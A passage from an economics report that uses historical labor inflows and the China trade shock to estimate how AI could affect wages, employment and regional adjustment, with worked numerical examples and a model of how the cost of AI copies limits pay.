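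AI also lacks local knowledge, such as which customer always pays late or why a company stopped using a supplier. Each immigrant in Israel had to learn this separately, over years, but an employer can write it down once and give it to every AI system it uses. The lack of local knowledge is therefore likely to last only months at firms that keep good records, and much longer at firms that don't.

The four to seven years that wages took to recover in Israel are therefore a doubtful guide to how long they would take to recover from AI. Investors there had time to adjust while the immigrant engineers were still working as welders. If AI reaches skilled work sooner than the immigrants did, more of the effective labor will arrive before capital has adjusted, and the initial wage losses in unlicensed professions could be larger than the 1 to 3% that Israelis experienced.

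## How firms and workers adjust over the following years

Most of the losses in the earlier cases shrank after a few years, as investors added equipment, firms changed their methods, and workers moved to other tasks or trained for different careers. The same adjustments would happen with AI, but some of them would help existing workers much less.

### Expellees in West Germany

The largest inflow with good long-run data came after the Second World War, when about 8 million ethnic Germans driven out of Eastern Europe arrived in West Germany, where 39 million people had lived in 1939. Bombing had destroyed much of the housing in the cities, so the occupation authorities sent most expellees to the countryside and restricted them from moving elsewhere until the late 1940s. By 1950, expellees made up 5% of the population in Rhineland-Palatinate and 33% in Schleswig-Holstein. They spoke German,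 had gone to German schools and had worked in every occupation, so they were very close substitutes for the existing workers.

In *The Employment Effects of Immigration*, Braun and Omar Mahmoud (2011) compared men in eight occupations across eleven states in September 1950. Where the expellees' share of an occupation was 10 percentage points higher, the employment rate of native men was 3 to 4 points lower. The losses came almost entirely from places with very large inflows. In their fitted curve, native employment is unchanged as the expellee share rises from zero to 15%, then falls by about 6 points as the share rises to 30%. They think a shortage of capital is a likely reason, since firms with bombed factories could equip only a limited number of extra workers. Industry-wide pay bargaining left little room for regional wages to adjust.

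The 15% threshold is uncertain. Differences between states account for 87% of the variation in expellee shares, so the bend in the curve depends mostly on three rural states. The threshold is also not a general rule, because Czech commuters displaced German workers at much smaller inflows. If AI did have such a threshold, the growth path used earlier would cross it in early 2029, and job losses would then rise even if there had been few before.

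Unemployment stayed high for years in the regions that took in the most people. Braun and Weber show in *How do regional labor markets adjust to immigration?* that the unemployment gap between regions jumped after the inflow and closed only gradually.

*Market Size and Spatial Growth* (Peters, 2022) followed more than 500 counties and found that manufacturing employment grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s where more expellees had settled. Few expellees could get farmland, so many went into factories. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The Long-Run Impact of Immigration on Local and Aggregate Productivity*, the share of expellees born between 1915 and 1919 who worked in manufacturing rose from 44% before the expulsion to 57% after it, while the share for natives of the same age hardly changed.

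Comparing counties cannot show what happened to the whole country, so Peters used a model to estimate it. In the model, the inflow lowers income per head by about 3% at first and raises it by about 12% after 25 years. A larger population gives firms a bigger market, which makes it worthwhile to develop more products, and each new idea makes the next one easier to find. This is a level effect, meaning income ends up higher but does not keep growing faster.

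The county evidence behind the model is disputed. Ciccone and Nimczik (2024), in a comment on *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, pointed out that Peters had not divided output by the number of residents in the later years. He had used a figure from German statistics that equals a county's population plus twice its net number of incoming commuters, so a county with 100,000 residents and 10,000 net incoming commuters counts as 120,000. When Ciccone and Nimczik divided by actual residents, the effect on output per head lost statistical significance in nearly all their tests, but they found a strong positive effect on output per worker. Peters (2024), in an update to *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, replied that he had meant to measure output per worker and that his results were essentially unchanged.

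Both findings can be true if counties with more expellees had fewer local jobs per resident. Higher productivity among people with jobs is therefore better established than a gain for the average resident. There is also some evidence of a lasting gain in income. A Cato Institute research brief estimates that output per worker and income per head are both around 13% higher today because of the refugees' arrival.

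Only part of this growth mechanism applies to AI. AI systems can help develop new products, but unlike the expellees, they do not buy furniture or cars. Peters also warns that the effect may be weaker in services, where most current AI is used. A gain in national income after 25 years would come too late to help someone who loses a job at 50.

### Investment

Capital is the main reason the standard model predicts that average wages recover. In Dustmann and Schönberg's version, if capital's share of income is one-third and incumbents keep working, each 1% of added labor raises the capital stock by

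(2/3) / (2/3 + λ) percent

where λ, as before, is larger the less capital responds to a higher return. If λ is 1, a 10% inflow brings in about 4% more capital, which is not enough to restore wages.

Economists know little about the value of λ. Dustmann and Schönberg cite studies in which firms invested more after immigration, but they know of none that directly estimates how readily local capital responds. Researchers have often assumed an answer instead. Borjas assumed in a 2003 study that capital did not respond at all, while Gianmarco Ottaviano and Giovanni Peri later assumed that it adjusted fully.

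The formula also leaves out how long the investment takes. Assuming investors close a fifth of the capital shortfall each year, wages would be 3.1% lower just after a single 10% inflow and 1.6% lower three years later. If AI labor instead tripled every year on the path used earlier, wages in the third year would be 3.7% lower, compared with 4.0% without any investment. Investment helps much less in the second case because most of the new labor has only just arrived.

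Much of the new investment in AI goes into data centers, which may not equip workers at all. Their chips can help a bookkeeper work faster, but they can also run an agent that replaces the bookkeeper and so adds to the labor supply. The AI investment boom is therefore poor evidence that wages will recover. Investment would help workers most where they need equipment that AI cannot use alone, as in laboratories and on building sites.

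### Technology

Firms can also change their methods to use more of whatever kind of labor is plentiful. *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (Lewis 2011) studied American metal and equipment plants in the 1980s and 1990s, when immigration increased the supply of less-skilled workers much faster in some cities than in others. Plants in the cities where the supply grew faster bought less automation machinery per unit of output. The machines replaced the least-skilled workers, so buying fewer machines preserved jobs that immigrants and less-skilled natives could do.

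Lewis's earlier working paper, *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique*, found the same pattern among plants in the same narrow industries, so differences in line of business don't fully explain it. A later review, *Immigration and Production Technology* (Lewis 2012), calculated that immigration affects relative wages 40% less when the model makes a reasonable allowance for machines that replace less-skilled workers and complement skilled ones. In the two-group example from the first section, that would cut the pay gap from 4.7% to 2.8%.

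The end of the Bracero program shows the same adjustment in reverse. The program let Mexican workers take seasonal jobs on American farms until the end of 1964, when the government ended it, partly to raise the pay of American farmworkers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, studied the exclusion of almost half a million of these workers and could not rule out that it had no effect on the labor market. In a state where braceros had made up 30% of seasonal farm labor, a model in which growers change nothing predicts a wage rise of about 12%. But farm wages rose no faster in the states that had relied on braceros than in other states.

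California's tomato growers could already buy a harvesting machine that roughly doubled the amount each worker picked, but few did while labor was plentiful. They switched to it rapidly once the braceros were gone. No such machine existed for crops such as lettuce and asparagus, and production of most of those crops fell. San, an economist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, concludes from changes in farm values that ending the bracero program left farm owners worse off despite the new technology.

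This kind of adjustment could hurt workers when the newcomers are AI systems. A plant that keeps welding by hand because immigrant welders are plentiful also keeps jobs for native welders. But a company that reorganizes around cheap AI will put its records into a form that software can read and remove steps that exist only so people can check each other's work, which makes AI more useful without creating much work for the people it replaces. The tomato harvest also suggests that restricting AI would raise wages less than supporters might hope wherever employers can turn to ordinary software or foreign suppliers.

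### Moving to other tasks

Immigrants with little education often speak the local language less well than natives. Giovanni Peri and Chad Sparber argued in 2009 that this protects natives, who can leave manual or routine jobs for work that depends more on communication and usually pays better. Dustmann and Schönberg give the example of native plumbers who move into certification or office work when immigrant plumbers arrive.

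The evidence on whether natives move to less manual work is mixed. Peri and Sparber found that the share of natives in such work rose where more immigrants settled, but the German border towns showed that this share can rise without anyone changing jobs. Mette Foged and Peri (2016) avoided this problem by following individual workers in Denmark, and found that natives moved to less manual work. They followed people for well over a decade, while the German records cover only five years after the inflow began, so workers in the border towns may have had too little time to switch.

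Even if the Danish result is typical, it is a poor guide to AI because language is one of current AI's strongest skills. The plumber who moved into the office would now be doing paperwork that an AI system can draft, so plumbing would be the safer job. People can still move into work that requires physical presence, a license or a customer's trust. But office workers who do so will often take a pay cut, whereas the natives in Peri and Sparber's account moved into better-paid work. Moving to other tasks should therefore protect employment better than it protects pay.

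### Education

Young people can respond before they choose a career. According to Dustmann and Schönberg, the evidence generally supports the idea that natives stay in school longer when low-skilled immigrants arrive. But more students dropped out of high school when the American fracking boom created jobs for people without diplomas.

A similar response to AI may have begun. Enrollment in US computer science programs fell in 2026, possibly because students expect AI to take entry-level coding jobs. Nobody has established the cause, and students may instead be reacting to layoffs that had little to do with AI.

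Even if AI is the cause, students' response may not do much to support pay. When students avoid an occupation that immigrants have entered, having fewer graduates supports the pay of the workers who remain. But if AI can do the work, employers can make up for the missing graduates by running more copies of it.

Students also have to guess what AI will be able to do when they graduate. An Israeli student in 1995 could see roughly how many Soviet engineers had arrived and what they could do. A student who enters college in 2026 will graduate in about 2030, and AI may change a great deal by then. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on some research tasks doubled in seven months, so even someone who took a seven-month course could have found the new skill much less scarce by the end. Education still helps, especially for work protected by law or by the need for physical presence, but it is a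 weaker remedy than it was for earlier inflows.

### New kinds of work

The best argument for optimism is that new tasks have appeared after every earlier wave of labor or machinery. Many of the factory jobs that expellees eventually filled did not exist when they arrived. David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. People in 1940 could not have listed those jobs, so our inability to list the jobs of 2050 is weak evidence that there will be few of them. AI may also create new work faster than earlier technologies did, because it lowers the cost of starting businesses and developing products.

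The historical evidence that new work will arrive in time is weaker. If 60% of employment moved into new kinds of work over 78 years, roughly 1% moved each year. On the growth path used earlier, AI adds labor equal to 1% of knowledge workers in 2026, 3% in 2027 and 9% in 2028. New work at its historical pace could absorb the 2026 increase but not the 2028 increase.

The effect on workers also depends on who gets the new work. In the model that Dustmann and Schönberg use to study technology, people's advantage over machines grows with task complexity, so people get the complex new tasks. This assumption was reasonable for harvesters and welding robots, which could do only the job they were built for. A general AI system may be able to do a new task as soon as someone thinks of it. New work would then raise output without much increase in demand for human workers, except where AI performs badly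 or customers want a human.

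## Regional effects and the China shock

Workers can also adjust to a shock by moving. If pay falls in one city, some people leave and others decide not to come, which spreads the loss across the rest of the country. This happened after a surge of Mexican immigration in 1995, but much less after Chinese imports began closing American factories. AI may weaken this adjustment further because it reaches every region at once.

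### Moving after the peso crisis

In December 1994 Mexico let its currency fall, and an economic crisis followed. In 1995, 200,000 to 300,000 more Mexicans moved to the United States than in a typical year of that decade, an increase of at least 40%. *Immigration and Wage Dynamics* (Monras 2020) compares places that received many of them with places that received few, using where Mexicans lived in 1980 to predict where the newcomers would settle. Most of the migrants had a high school diploma or less, so Monras looked for losses among natives with the same schooling. The table shows the change in their wages for each 1% that the migrants added to the low-skilled workforce.

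| Years after the shock | Comparing states | Comparing metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | −0.7% | −1.4% |
| 1995 to 1996 | −0.6% | −1.3% |
| 1995 to 1997 | −0.6% | −1.2% |
| 1995 to 1998 | −0.4% | −0.9% |

Each row averages over all the years since the shock, so the drop in the last row implies that the effect was close to zero by 1998. The state estimates are more reliable because the metropolitan comparison also shows an apparent loss of 0.7% in 1991, well before the crisis.

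Wages recovered largely because people moved. In 1995 the low-skilled share of a state's population rose about one-for-one with the arrivals. About three-quarters of that rise disappeared the following year, though this estimate is imprecise. Monras found in *Economic Shocks and Internal Migration* that most of the response to a local shock comes from changes in how many people move in, so a region can adjust without many residents leaving. The German border towns also adjusted mostly in this way.

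Workers who moved between states spread the harm from immigration across the country but did not remove it. When Monras grouped low-skilled workers by age instead of by state, a 10% inflow over the 1990s lowered a group's wages by about 5% and its employment rate by about 6%. People who had started work in years of high immigration were still worse off in 2000. Comparing states over the same decade shows half the wage loss and almost no loss of employment, so a forecaster who looked only at states would have concluded that most of the harm was gone.

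### Imports as foreign labor

This report includes trade shocks because imported goods are made with foreign labor. When shops replace American shoes with Chinese ones, American shoemakers compete with more workers, even though no Chinese shoemaker has moved. Like AI, foreign factory workers also spend almost nothing in the towns whose workers they compete with.

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured this competition area by area in 2013. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, used a later version of the method to follow both areas and workers until 2019. They calculate a commuting zone's exposure as

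Σ (share of local workers in industry j) × (rise in Chinese imports in j ÷ size of the US market for j)

added up over all industries. If a tenth of an area's workers make furniture, and Chinese furniture imports grow by 30% of the American furniture market, furniture adds 3 percentage points to the area's exposure.

Imports can also rise because Americans want to buy more furniture, which would help local factories. Autor and colleagues therefore used only the part of the rise they could predict from Chinese sales to eight other rich countries. They also adjusted for the share of each area's jobs that were in manufacturing, so the results reflect what its factories made rather than how much it relied on them for jobs.

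China's share of the American market for manufactured goods rose from 2.0% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007 and then leveled off. EIG cites estimates of 1 to 2 million U.S. jobs lost. That is small next to the roughly 30 million American jobs that layoffs and business closures end every year, but a few manufacturing areas in the Midwest and South bore much of the loss.

### Places recovered better than workers

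The table shows the effect of increasing an area's exposure by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much areas differ. The first three rows are percentages of an area's working-age population in 2000.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people with a job (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

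By 2019 the more exposed areas had lost about one in seven of their manufacturing jobs, but their total employment had grown. Their populations had grown faster, so the share of people with a job was probably still lower than in other areas, although the estimated difference for 2019 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Most of the new jobs went to people who had never held the jobs that were lost. Many were young adults who had been under 18 in 2000, or immigrants in their first recorded American job. College graduates accounted for more than 95% of the net gain in employment. The growth was mainly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and the lowest-paid third of jobs made up 62% of the net gain.

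American-born workers without a college degree lost the most. Black workers in this group lost nearly as many jobs as white workers, although manufacturing employed more than seven white workers for every Black worker.

Factory workers who found other work in the same area account for only about a seventh of the fall in manufacturing employment. More than half came from young people who would otherwise have taken factory jobs. This supports the prediction from the German border towns that employers make much of the adjustment by hiring fewer people, even when the shock reduces their sales instead of giving them cheaper workers.

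Like other comparisons between regions, these estimates leave out anything that happened everywhere, such as cheaper goods or a national loss of jobs.

### Why so few people left

Autor and colleagues found that people in the hardest-hit areas became less likely to take jobs elsewhere, although economists had expected workers to leave. For each standard deviation of exposure, moves to jobs in other areas fell by about 0.3% of the working-age population, and moves in from other areas fell by about 0.6%. Migration between areas therefore reduced the local workforce slightly, but only because fewer people moved in.

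One explanation is that Americans have become less mobile. In the podcast interview *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (The New Bazaar, 2026), EIG chief economist Adam Ozimek argues that less-skilled workers in particular get stuck in struggling places. But Foschi (2025) finds no decline since the 1950s in how strongly migration responds to changes in employment. When a region gains jobs, population growth accounts for about 60% of the gain after five years, and people aged 20 to 35 respond most. Both can be right if Americans move less often in general but still follow good jobs. The 60% figure also describes only places that gained jobs, and people may be quicker to move to a booming region than to leave a struggling one.

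Migration also depends on the type of shock. Wasser and Wozniak (2026) compared several common measures of local shocks on a consistent basis and found that trade shocks produced little migration, while broader changes in labor demand produced a meaningful amount. A general unwillingness to move cannot explain that difference.

Borusyak, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2023), in *Understanding Migration Responses to Local Shocks*, offer a better explanation. A furniture worker gains little by moving from one furniture town to another if imports have hit both. Workers who find it hard to change industries face the same shock wherever they go. In simulations based on Brazilian data, the usual comparison between places missed about half of the movement that industry shocks had caused. A study may therefore find no migration because people had nowhere better to go, even though they were able to move.

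This explanation implies a worse outlook for workers under AI than simple immobility would, because even people eager to move would gain little by moving if employers everywhere use the same AI.

### Comparing exposure to China and to AI

EIG's 2026 analysis reaches a more hopeful conclusion by comparing which workers and places the two shocks would hit. For China, it counts workers as highly exposed if Chinese imports, as a share of their industry's output, rose by at least 15 percentage points between 1991 and 2007. About 6 million workers were highly exposed, all in manufacturing, while 82% of American workers had no measured exposure.

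For AI, EIG uses Tyna Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes. Nobody knows how many of a job's tasks AI must be able to do before the worker is at risk, so EIG tries several cutoffs. Under 1% of workers are in occupations where AI could do 90% of the tasks, and 27% are in occupations where it could do half.

| | Highly exposed to China | Highly exposed to AI |
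|---|---|---|
| Share of American workers | 5% | Under 1% to 27% |
| High school diploma or less | More than half | 17% of the broadest group |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% of the broadest group |
| Among the top third of earners | About a third | 43% of the broadest group, nearly two-thirds of the narrowest |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed commuting zones | 5.8 times the average | 1.2 times the average |

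EIG bases its optimism on earlier research on the China shock. Over 16 years, low-paid manufacturing workers in highly exposed industries lost the equivalent of about 1.2 years of their starting pay compared with similar workers in other industries. The best-paid third lost essentially nothing. They tended to leave early for other firms and industries, while lower-paid workers stayed until the mass layoffs. EIG concludes that AI threatens the kinds of people and places that came through the China shock well.

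### Problems with the comparison

Autor and colleagues found that the best-paid third of factory workers in exposed areas also lost jobs in the first decade, though their employment had nearly caught up by 2019. A long-run average would similarly understate the harm to an accountant who needed over a decade to recover from AI.

High earners recovered partly because their education gave them more alternatives in other industries. An engineer at a computer factory could look for work in the industries that employed the 82% of workers not exposed to Chinese imports, and employment of college graduates kept growing even in the hardest-hit areas. Someone who loses a job in accounting or programming to AI will mostly be qualified for other skilled desk work, much of which AI can also do. Because AI may leave educated workers with fewer alternatives, the China evidence probably overstates how easily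 they will recover.

Ozimek cites Raleigh and San Jose as areas that faced heavy Chinese competition but did fine because they had many skilled workers. Autor and colleagues left San Jose out of their analysis because its growth in high-wage jobs outside manufacturing was so unusual. That growth helped San Jose replace its factories, so we can learn little from its experience about what would happen if AI reduced demand for those same high-wage jobs.

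The finding that AI exposure varies little between regions is more convincing, though part of the contrast with the China shock is arithmetic. Most workers had no exposure to Chinese imports, so the average was low and a few places could be many times above it. Nearly every area has office work that AI could speed up, so the average is higher. If 27% of workers are exposed on average, no area can exceed 3.7 times that, even if every worker there is exposed.

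An evenly spread shock can be small or large. Suppose job losses are proportional to exposure. If a China-like shock eliminates 1% of jobs in the average area, the ten most exposed areas lose 5.8%. If AI eliminates 5% of jobs in the average area, the ten most exposed lose 6%. The worst-hit areas lose about the same share of jobs in both cases, but in the AI case the rest of the country is nearly as badly off, so moving elsewhere would do little to help displaced workers.

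The estimate of AI job losses depends mostly on the cutoff for counting a job as highly exposed. The China shock eliminated 1 to 2 million jobs for 6 million highly exposed workers, or one for every three to six. At the same ratio, AI would eliminate fewer than 0.3% of American jobs under the narrowest definition of exposure and 4.5 to 9% under the broadest. There is no strong reason to expect the same ratio, since AI can do half of a person's tasks and leave the person busier with the other half. The task ratings also date from the time of GPT-4, and later models can do much more.

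AI could also arrive faster than Chinese imports did. China's share of the market for manufactured goods rose by about 6 percentage points in seven years, whereas on the growth path used earlier, AI adds 13 percentage points of labor to knowledge work in three years. EIG replies that data centers take time to build and that shortages have already raised equipment prices, but the growth path already accounts for the supply of chips. Even low-skilled workers in the 1990s took about two years to spread one year's inflow across the country.

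### What national policy and productive firms can do

EIG's best argument is that national policy works better against a broad shock than against a regional one. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it could not cut rates to help a few furniture towns while national unemployment was low. If AI reduced employment and spending everywhere, the Federal Reserve could cut rates for everyone, and Congress could cut taxes or send people money. AI would also lower the cost of many services, which would leave more room for stimulus before inflation became a problem.

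Such policies can replace lost spending more easily than lost demand for a skill. If people spend a tax cut on services that companies produce with AI, those companies will need few extra workers. Stimulus would do most for work that AI does badly, such as construction and care, and least for the office workers who had lost their jobs. The prospect of stimulus is therefore a good reason to expect a milder recession, but a weaker reason to expect displaced workers to regain their old pay.

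Local restrictions are unlikely to protect wages much. In Monras's model, if Arizona alone had kept out all Mexican immigrants in the 1990s, its low-skilled workers would have earned only 1 to 3% more, because people move between states. Workers in a state that restricted AI would probably gain even less, because customers could buy the same work from companies in other states.

The shock may also be milder if, as Autor expects, AI makes many firms more productive. A furniture factory that loses its customers may close, which also hurts its suppliers and reduces the town's tax revenue. By contrast, an insurance company that uses AI can cut staff and still grow. According to Rogelberg, Autor also expects AI to affect particular job functions across many industries and regions, without eliminating any one profession.

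But a firm's gains may not help the town around it. *Local Shocks and Internal Migration* compares Chinese imports with industrial robots, which also raise the productivity of the firms that buy them. Both greatly reduced American manufacturing employment, but only robots led to a sizable fall in local population. The paper attributes the difference to jobs outside manufacturing, which robots reduced and Chinese imports did not. AI resembles robots more than imports in this respect. Local shops and services could therefore lose jobs even where the companies using AI do well.

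### Office cities and exporters of services

Job losses from AI will probably be less concentrated by region than those from Chinese imports, but moving will help workers less. Young people, who usually move most readily, will gain little from moving if employers everywhere are cutting the same entry-level jobs. Moving should still help people who can also change occupation, for example by leaving an office job for a trade in a city that is short of tradespeople.

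Some American cities could still do much worse than the average. In a city where office staff hold 30% of the jobs and earn twice as much as everyone else, they receive 46% of local pay. Losing some of those jobs would hurt restaurants, shops and landlords more than losing the same number of jobs with average pay.

EIG's measure also shows where the tasks are but doesn't predict which offices companies will close. An insurer that does similar work in five cities may keep its headquarters and close a claims office in a smaller city. Places that do routine office work for companies based elsewhere are therefore at greater risk than their exposure suggests.

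Countries that export services face the closest parallel to the China shock. In India and the Philippines, millions of people write software, process records or answer calls for foreign companies. If an American bank replaces an outside call center with AI, the bank gets the savings and the call center loses a customer. For the exporter, AI is then a purely negative shock, as Chinese imports were for American manufacturers.

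Workers in Manila also have fewer ways to adjust than workers in Ohio. They cannot freely move to the countries that gain from cheaper services, and their central bank cannot restore foreign demand. A weaker currency could help by making the remaining exports cheaper. Low wages also offer some protection, because AI must cost less to undercut a call center in Manila than one in Ohio, but that protection shrinks as computing gets cheaper. The most concentrated regional losses will probably be in cities abroad that sell routine office work, even if the United States sees no repeat of the China shock.

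## How copying changes the effect on wages

Economists who study migration can start from the number of newcomers and estimate the effect on wages. The number of copies of an AI system isn't fixed, so for work that AI can fully replace, a forecaster has to start from the cost of one more copy. That cost determines both the wage and the number of copies.

### The cost of a copy as a ceiling

Suppose AI and people are perfect substitutes for some task, so employers care only about the price. Let w be the hourly wage and c the price of a human-equivalent hour of AI, including chips, electricity, the seller's profit and the time people spend checking the results. If w is higher than c, an employer saves the difference on every hour it gives to AI, and competitors that keep paying w lose customers. Employers stop switching only when pay has fallen to c or nobody does the task for a wage anymore.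 For anyone still doing the task, then,

w ≤ c

This result does not depend on the number of people in the occupation. If half of them retired, the rest still could not earn more than c, because their employers would run more copies instead.

As long as AI does some of the task, c is also a floor. A person who offers to work for slightly less than c is cheaper than AI, so employers would hire that person first.

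*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* reaches the same result in a model of a whole economy, where the wage of replaceable workers equals the price of AI. The model also includes the people who build AI. In its main illustration, replaceable workers, AI builders and everyone else start with equal numbers and equal pay, and building AI takes equal contributions from the first two groups. The model's equations imply that by the time AI has taken over all the replaceable work in ordinary production, replaceable workers earn 45% less than at the start, AI builders earn 65% more, and everyone else earns 10% more. After that, all three groups' pay rises in line with output, because replaceable workers still have jobs training and testing AI. If they had no part in building AI, their pay would keep falling as it improved.

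If a monopoly sold AI, it would supply less at a higher price. Workers would be displaced more slowly and replaceable workers' wages would fall less, but the economy as a whole would produce less. Human checking also raises the ceiling on their wages. If someone who earns $30 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each hour of AI work, c rises by $5.

### A worked example

Suppose an occupation pays $30 an hour and an hour of equivalent AI work costs $6, the figure Milkweed derived from software tests. Suppose also that the inverse labor demand elasticity is between −0.78 and −1.8, the range in immigration studies that found a wage loss.

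If human newcomers raise the total amount of labor by 10%, pay falls by roughly 8 to 18%, to between $27.70 and $24.60. The inflow then ends, and pay stops falling.

If the newcomers are AI systems that can do the whole job, and nothing limits the number of copies, employers still save about $20 an hour at those wages by adding more, so pay falls toward $6 an hour, a drop of 80%. The elasticity then affects how many copies that takes, but not the final wage. If each further 1% of labor lowers the current wage by 1.8%, the occupation's total labor has to reach 2.4 times its original size. If it lowers the wage by 0.78%, total labor has to reach 7.9 times its original size. In an occupation of one million people who all stayed, that would take between 1.4 and 6.9 million human-equivalent AI workers.

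Few people would stay for $6. Those who could earn $20 elsewhere would leave long before pay fell that far, and employers could not legally offer $6 where the minimum wage is higher. A forecaster should therefore expect jobs in such an occupation to disappear, rather than wait for a $6 wage to show up in the data. The people who leave would add a fixed number of workers to the occupations they enter, so the historical estimates apply again there.

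Most jobs include something AI cannot do. Suppose 30% of the work still needs a person, in fixed proportion, so that what used to be an hour's work now takes 18 minutes of human time and 42 minutes of AI. At unchanged pay it costs

0.3 × $30 + 0.7 × $6 = $13.20

Each unit of output needs only 30% as much human labor as before, so output must grow 3.3-fold to keep everyone employed. Whether customers will buy that much depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the required elasticity is

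ln(3.33) ÷ ln(30 / 13.20) ≈ 1.5

The table shows what happens at other values. The middle column holds pay at $30 and lets the number of jobs change, while the right-hand column holds the number of jobs fixed and lets pay change.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in jobs if pay stays at $30 | Pay if everyone keeps a job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −55% | $6 |
| 1 | −32% | $16 |
| 1.5 | +3% | $31 |
| 2 | +55% | $41 |

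In the first row, pay stops falling at $6 because people at that wage can take some of the replaceable work back from AI.

The example is favorable to workers because it counts labor as the product's only cost. If rent, materials and other inputs make up half the original price, the same saving lowers the price by only 28%, and keeping everyone employed would require a demand elasticity of about 3.7, which few products have.

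Cheaper AI lowers the wage ceiling for fully replaceable work but raises the wage that keeps everyone employed where people still do part of the job. If AI work cost $1 an hour instead of $6, the ceiling would drop to $1. But where people still do 30% of the work and the elasticity of demand is 1, the wage that keeps everyone employed would rise from $16 to about $28, because customers would pay less for the AI's part and have more left for the human part. These workers are more threatened by AI that learns more of their job. With an elasticity of 1.5 and AI at $6 an hour, halving the human share to 15% lowers that wage from $31 to about $22.

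### Comparative advantage and scarce computing

Pay falls to $6 an hour only if employers can get as many copies as they want. If the available chips could add only 10% to the occupation's labor, employers would bid the price of an hour of AI work up to about $25 to $28, even though it cost $6 to supply. Pay would fall no further than it would after a 10% inflow of people. The chips' owners would keep the difference between the price and the $6 cost, which would give them a strong reason to build more chips.

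Noah Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that this kind of scarcity could protect human jobs even if AI became better at everything. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what they are best at relative to the other things they could do. An investor who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals.

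In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value when AI works as a doctor for an hour and $2,000 when it works as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using the computing power for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine, so the human doctor sees the patient.

This is consistent with the wage ceiling. If one appointment with the AI is as good as five with the human doctor, the AI's equivalent of one human appointment costs $400 in lost engineering, which sets the ceiling. The human doctor's appointment produces $200, well below that. But if the computing for one AI appointment were worth less than $1,000 in its other uses, the ceiling would drop below $200, and the doctor would have to accept lower pay or lose the patient. The doctor's position therefore depends on how much other valuable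 work there is for the chips.

Smith disputes the prediction that computing will become very cheap, arguing that more AI makes society richer and that richer people spend more, which keeps raising the value of AI's best uses. But the price of computing depends on the least valuable use that still gets any, not the most valuable one. If the supply of chips grows faster than the list of $2,000 engineering projects, chip owners will turn to projects worth $1,500, then $1,000, and eventually to medical appointments. Spending could grow fast enough to prevent this, but that isn't guaranteed.

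When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that the good outcome was only a possibility. It depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of chips or legal restrictions on the land and energy that data centers may use. An energy shortage alone is not such a limit, because people need energy too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once cars arrived, horse owners found better uses for the stables and the time spent caring for the animals. Smith doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI, because chip factories are very hard to build and their cost has doubled about every four years.

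Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, disagree. They expect that computing may earn very high returns at first, but may earn no more than any other kind of capital once investors have built enough of it, which could take a long time. Other critics object to the principle itself. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. According to *Why I'm worried about job loss*, people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of their current pay. Both points are correct, and Smith's own caveats allow for them.

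The scarcity of AI chips protects workers as a group much better than it protects any one occupation. At the rate of chips per worker used earlier, running enough AI copies to push pay down to $6 in an occupation of one million people would take 1 to 4% of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Doing the same to all of the world's knowledge workers would take 8 to 41 times as many chips as were sold by then. So for the next few years, employers in one occupation can get all the AI they want by outbidding others, but employers in every occupation can't do this at once.

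If current AI systems could fully replace workers who earn $30 an hour, employers would have bid up the $6 price of AI, or wages would have fallen, until the two were equal. The gap remains mainly because AI cannot yet do most jobs in full and because employers take time to reorganize work.

### Models in which AI can raise wages

In cases between perfect substitutes and fixed proportions, employers can replace some human work with AI, but each further replacement is harder. In two models from 2026, AI hurts wages or jobs in these cases only if replacement is easy enough.

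Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, combines ordinary capital with a mix of human and AI labor. More AI makes each person more productive, because ordinary capital and the people who use it now have more help. It also competes with people for the same work. Wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is greater than

1 / α

where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. With α at 0.33, the threshold is about 3. The two-group example in the first section has the same threshold, with newcomers in place of AI.

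Yango sets the elasticity at 2, so AI raises wages in the model, and calls a value above the threshold empirically implausible. The evidence for that is thin, because the estimates Yango cites, mostly between 0.4 and 0.7 with one as high as 1.3, measure how easily employers replace workers with capital in general. An AI agent that can do everything a bookkeeper does is a much closer substitute for the bookkeeper. Yango's model also produces the ceiling as the elasticity grows without limit. The rental price of AI then equals the wage times the amount of human work each unit of AI can do, and both the rental price and the wage fall as AI accumulates.

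*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a developing country that imports AI. Cheaper AI makes registered firms more productive, so they expand, but it also replaces some of their workers. When consumers switch easily between products, the expansion outweighs the displacement up to an elasticity of about 1.88. As in the worked example, responsive customers help workers because higher sales can make up for the human labor that each product no longer needs.

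Both models hold the elasticity fixed while AI gets cheaper or more plentiful, but in practice it should rise as AI learns more of each job. An AI that can draft letters complements an office manager, while one that can also handle the calls, the budget and the complaints may replace the manager. A forecaster who estimates the elasticity from the letter-drafting AI will be too optimistic about how the more capable one affects wages.

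### When AI can do almost every task

Korinek and Suh model this change. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing each takes. Machines can do every task below a line that moves up over time, and only people can do the rest. Within an automated task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, but the tasks complement one another.

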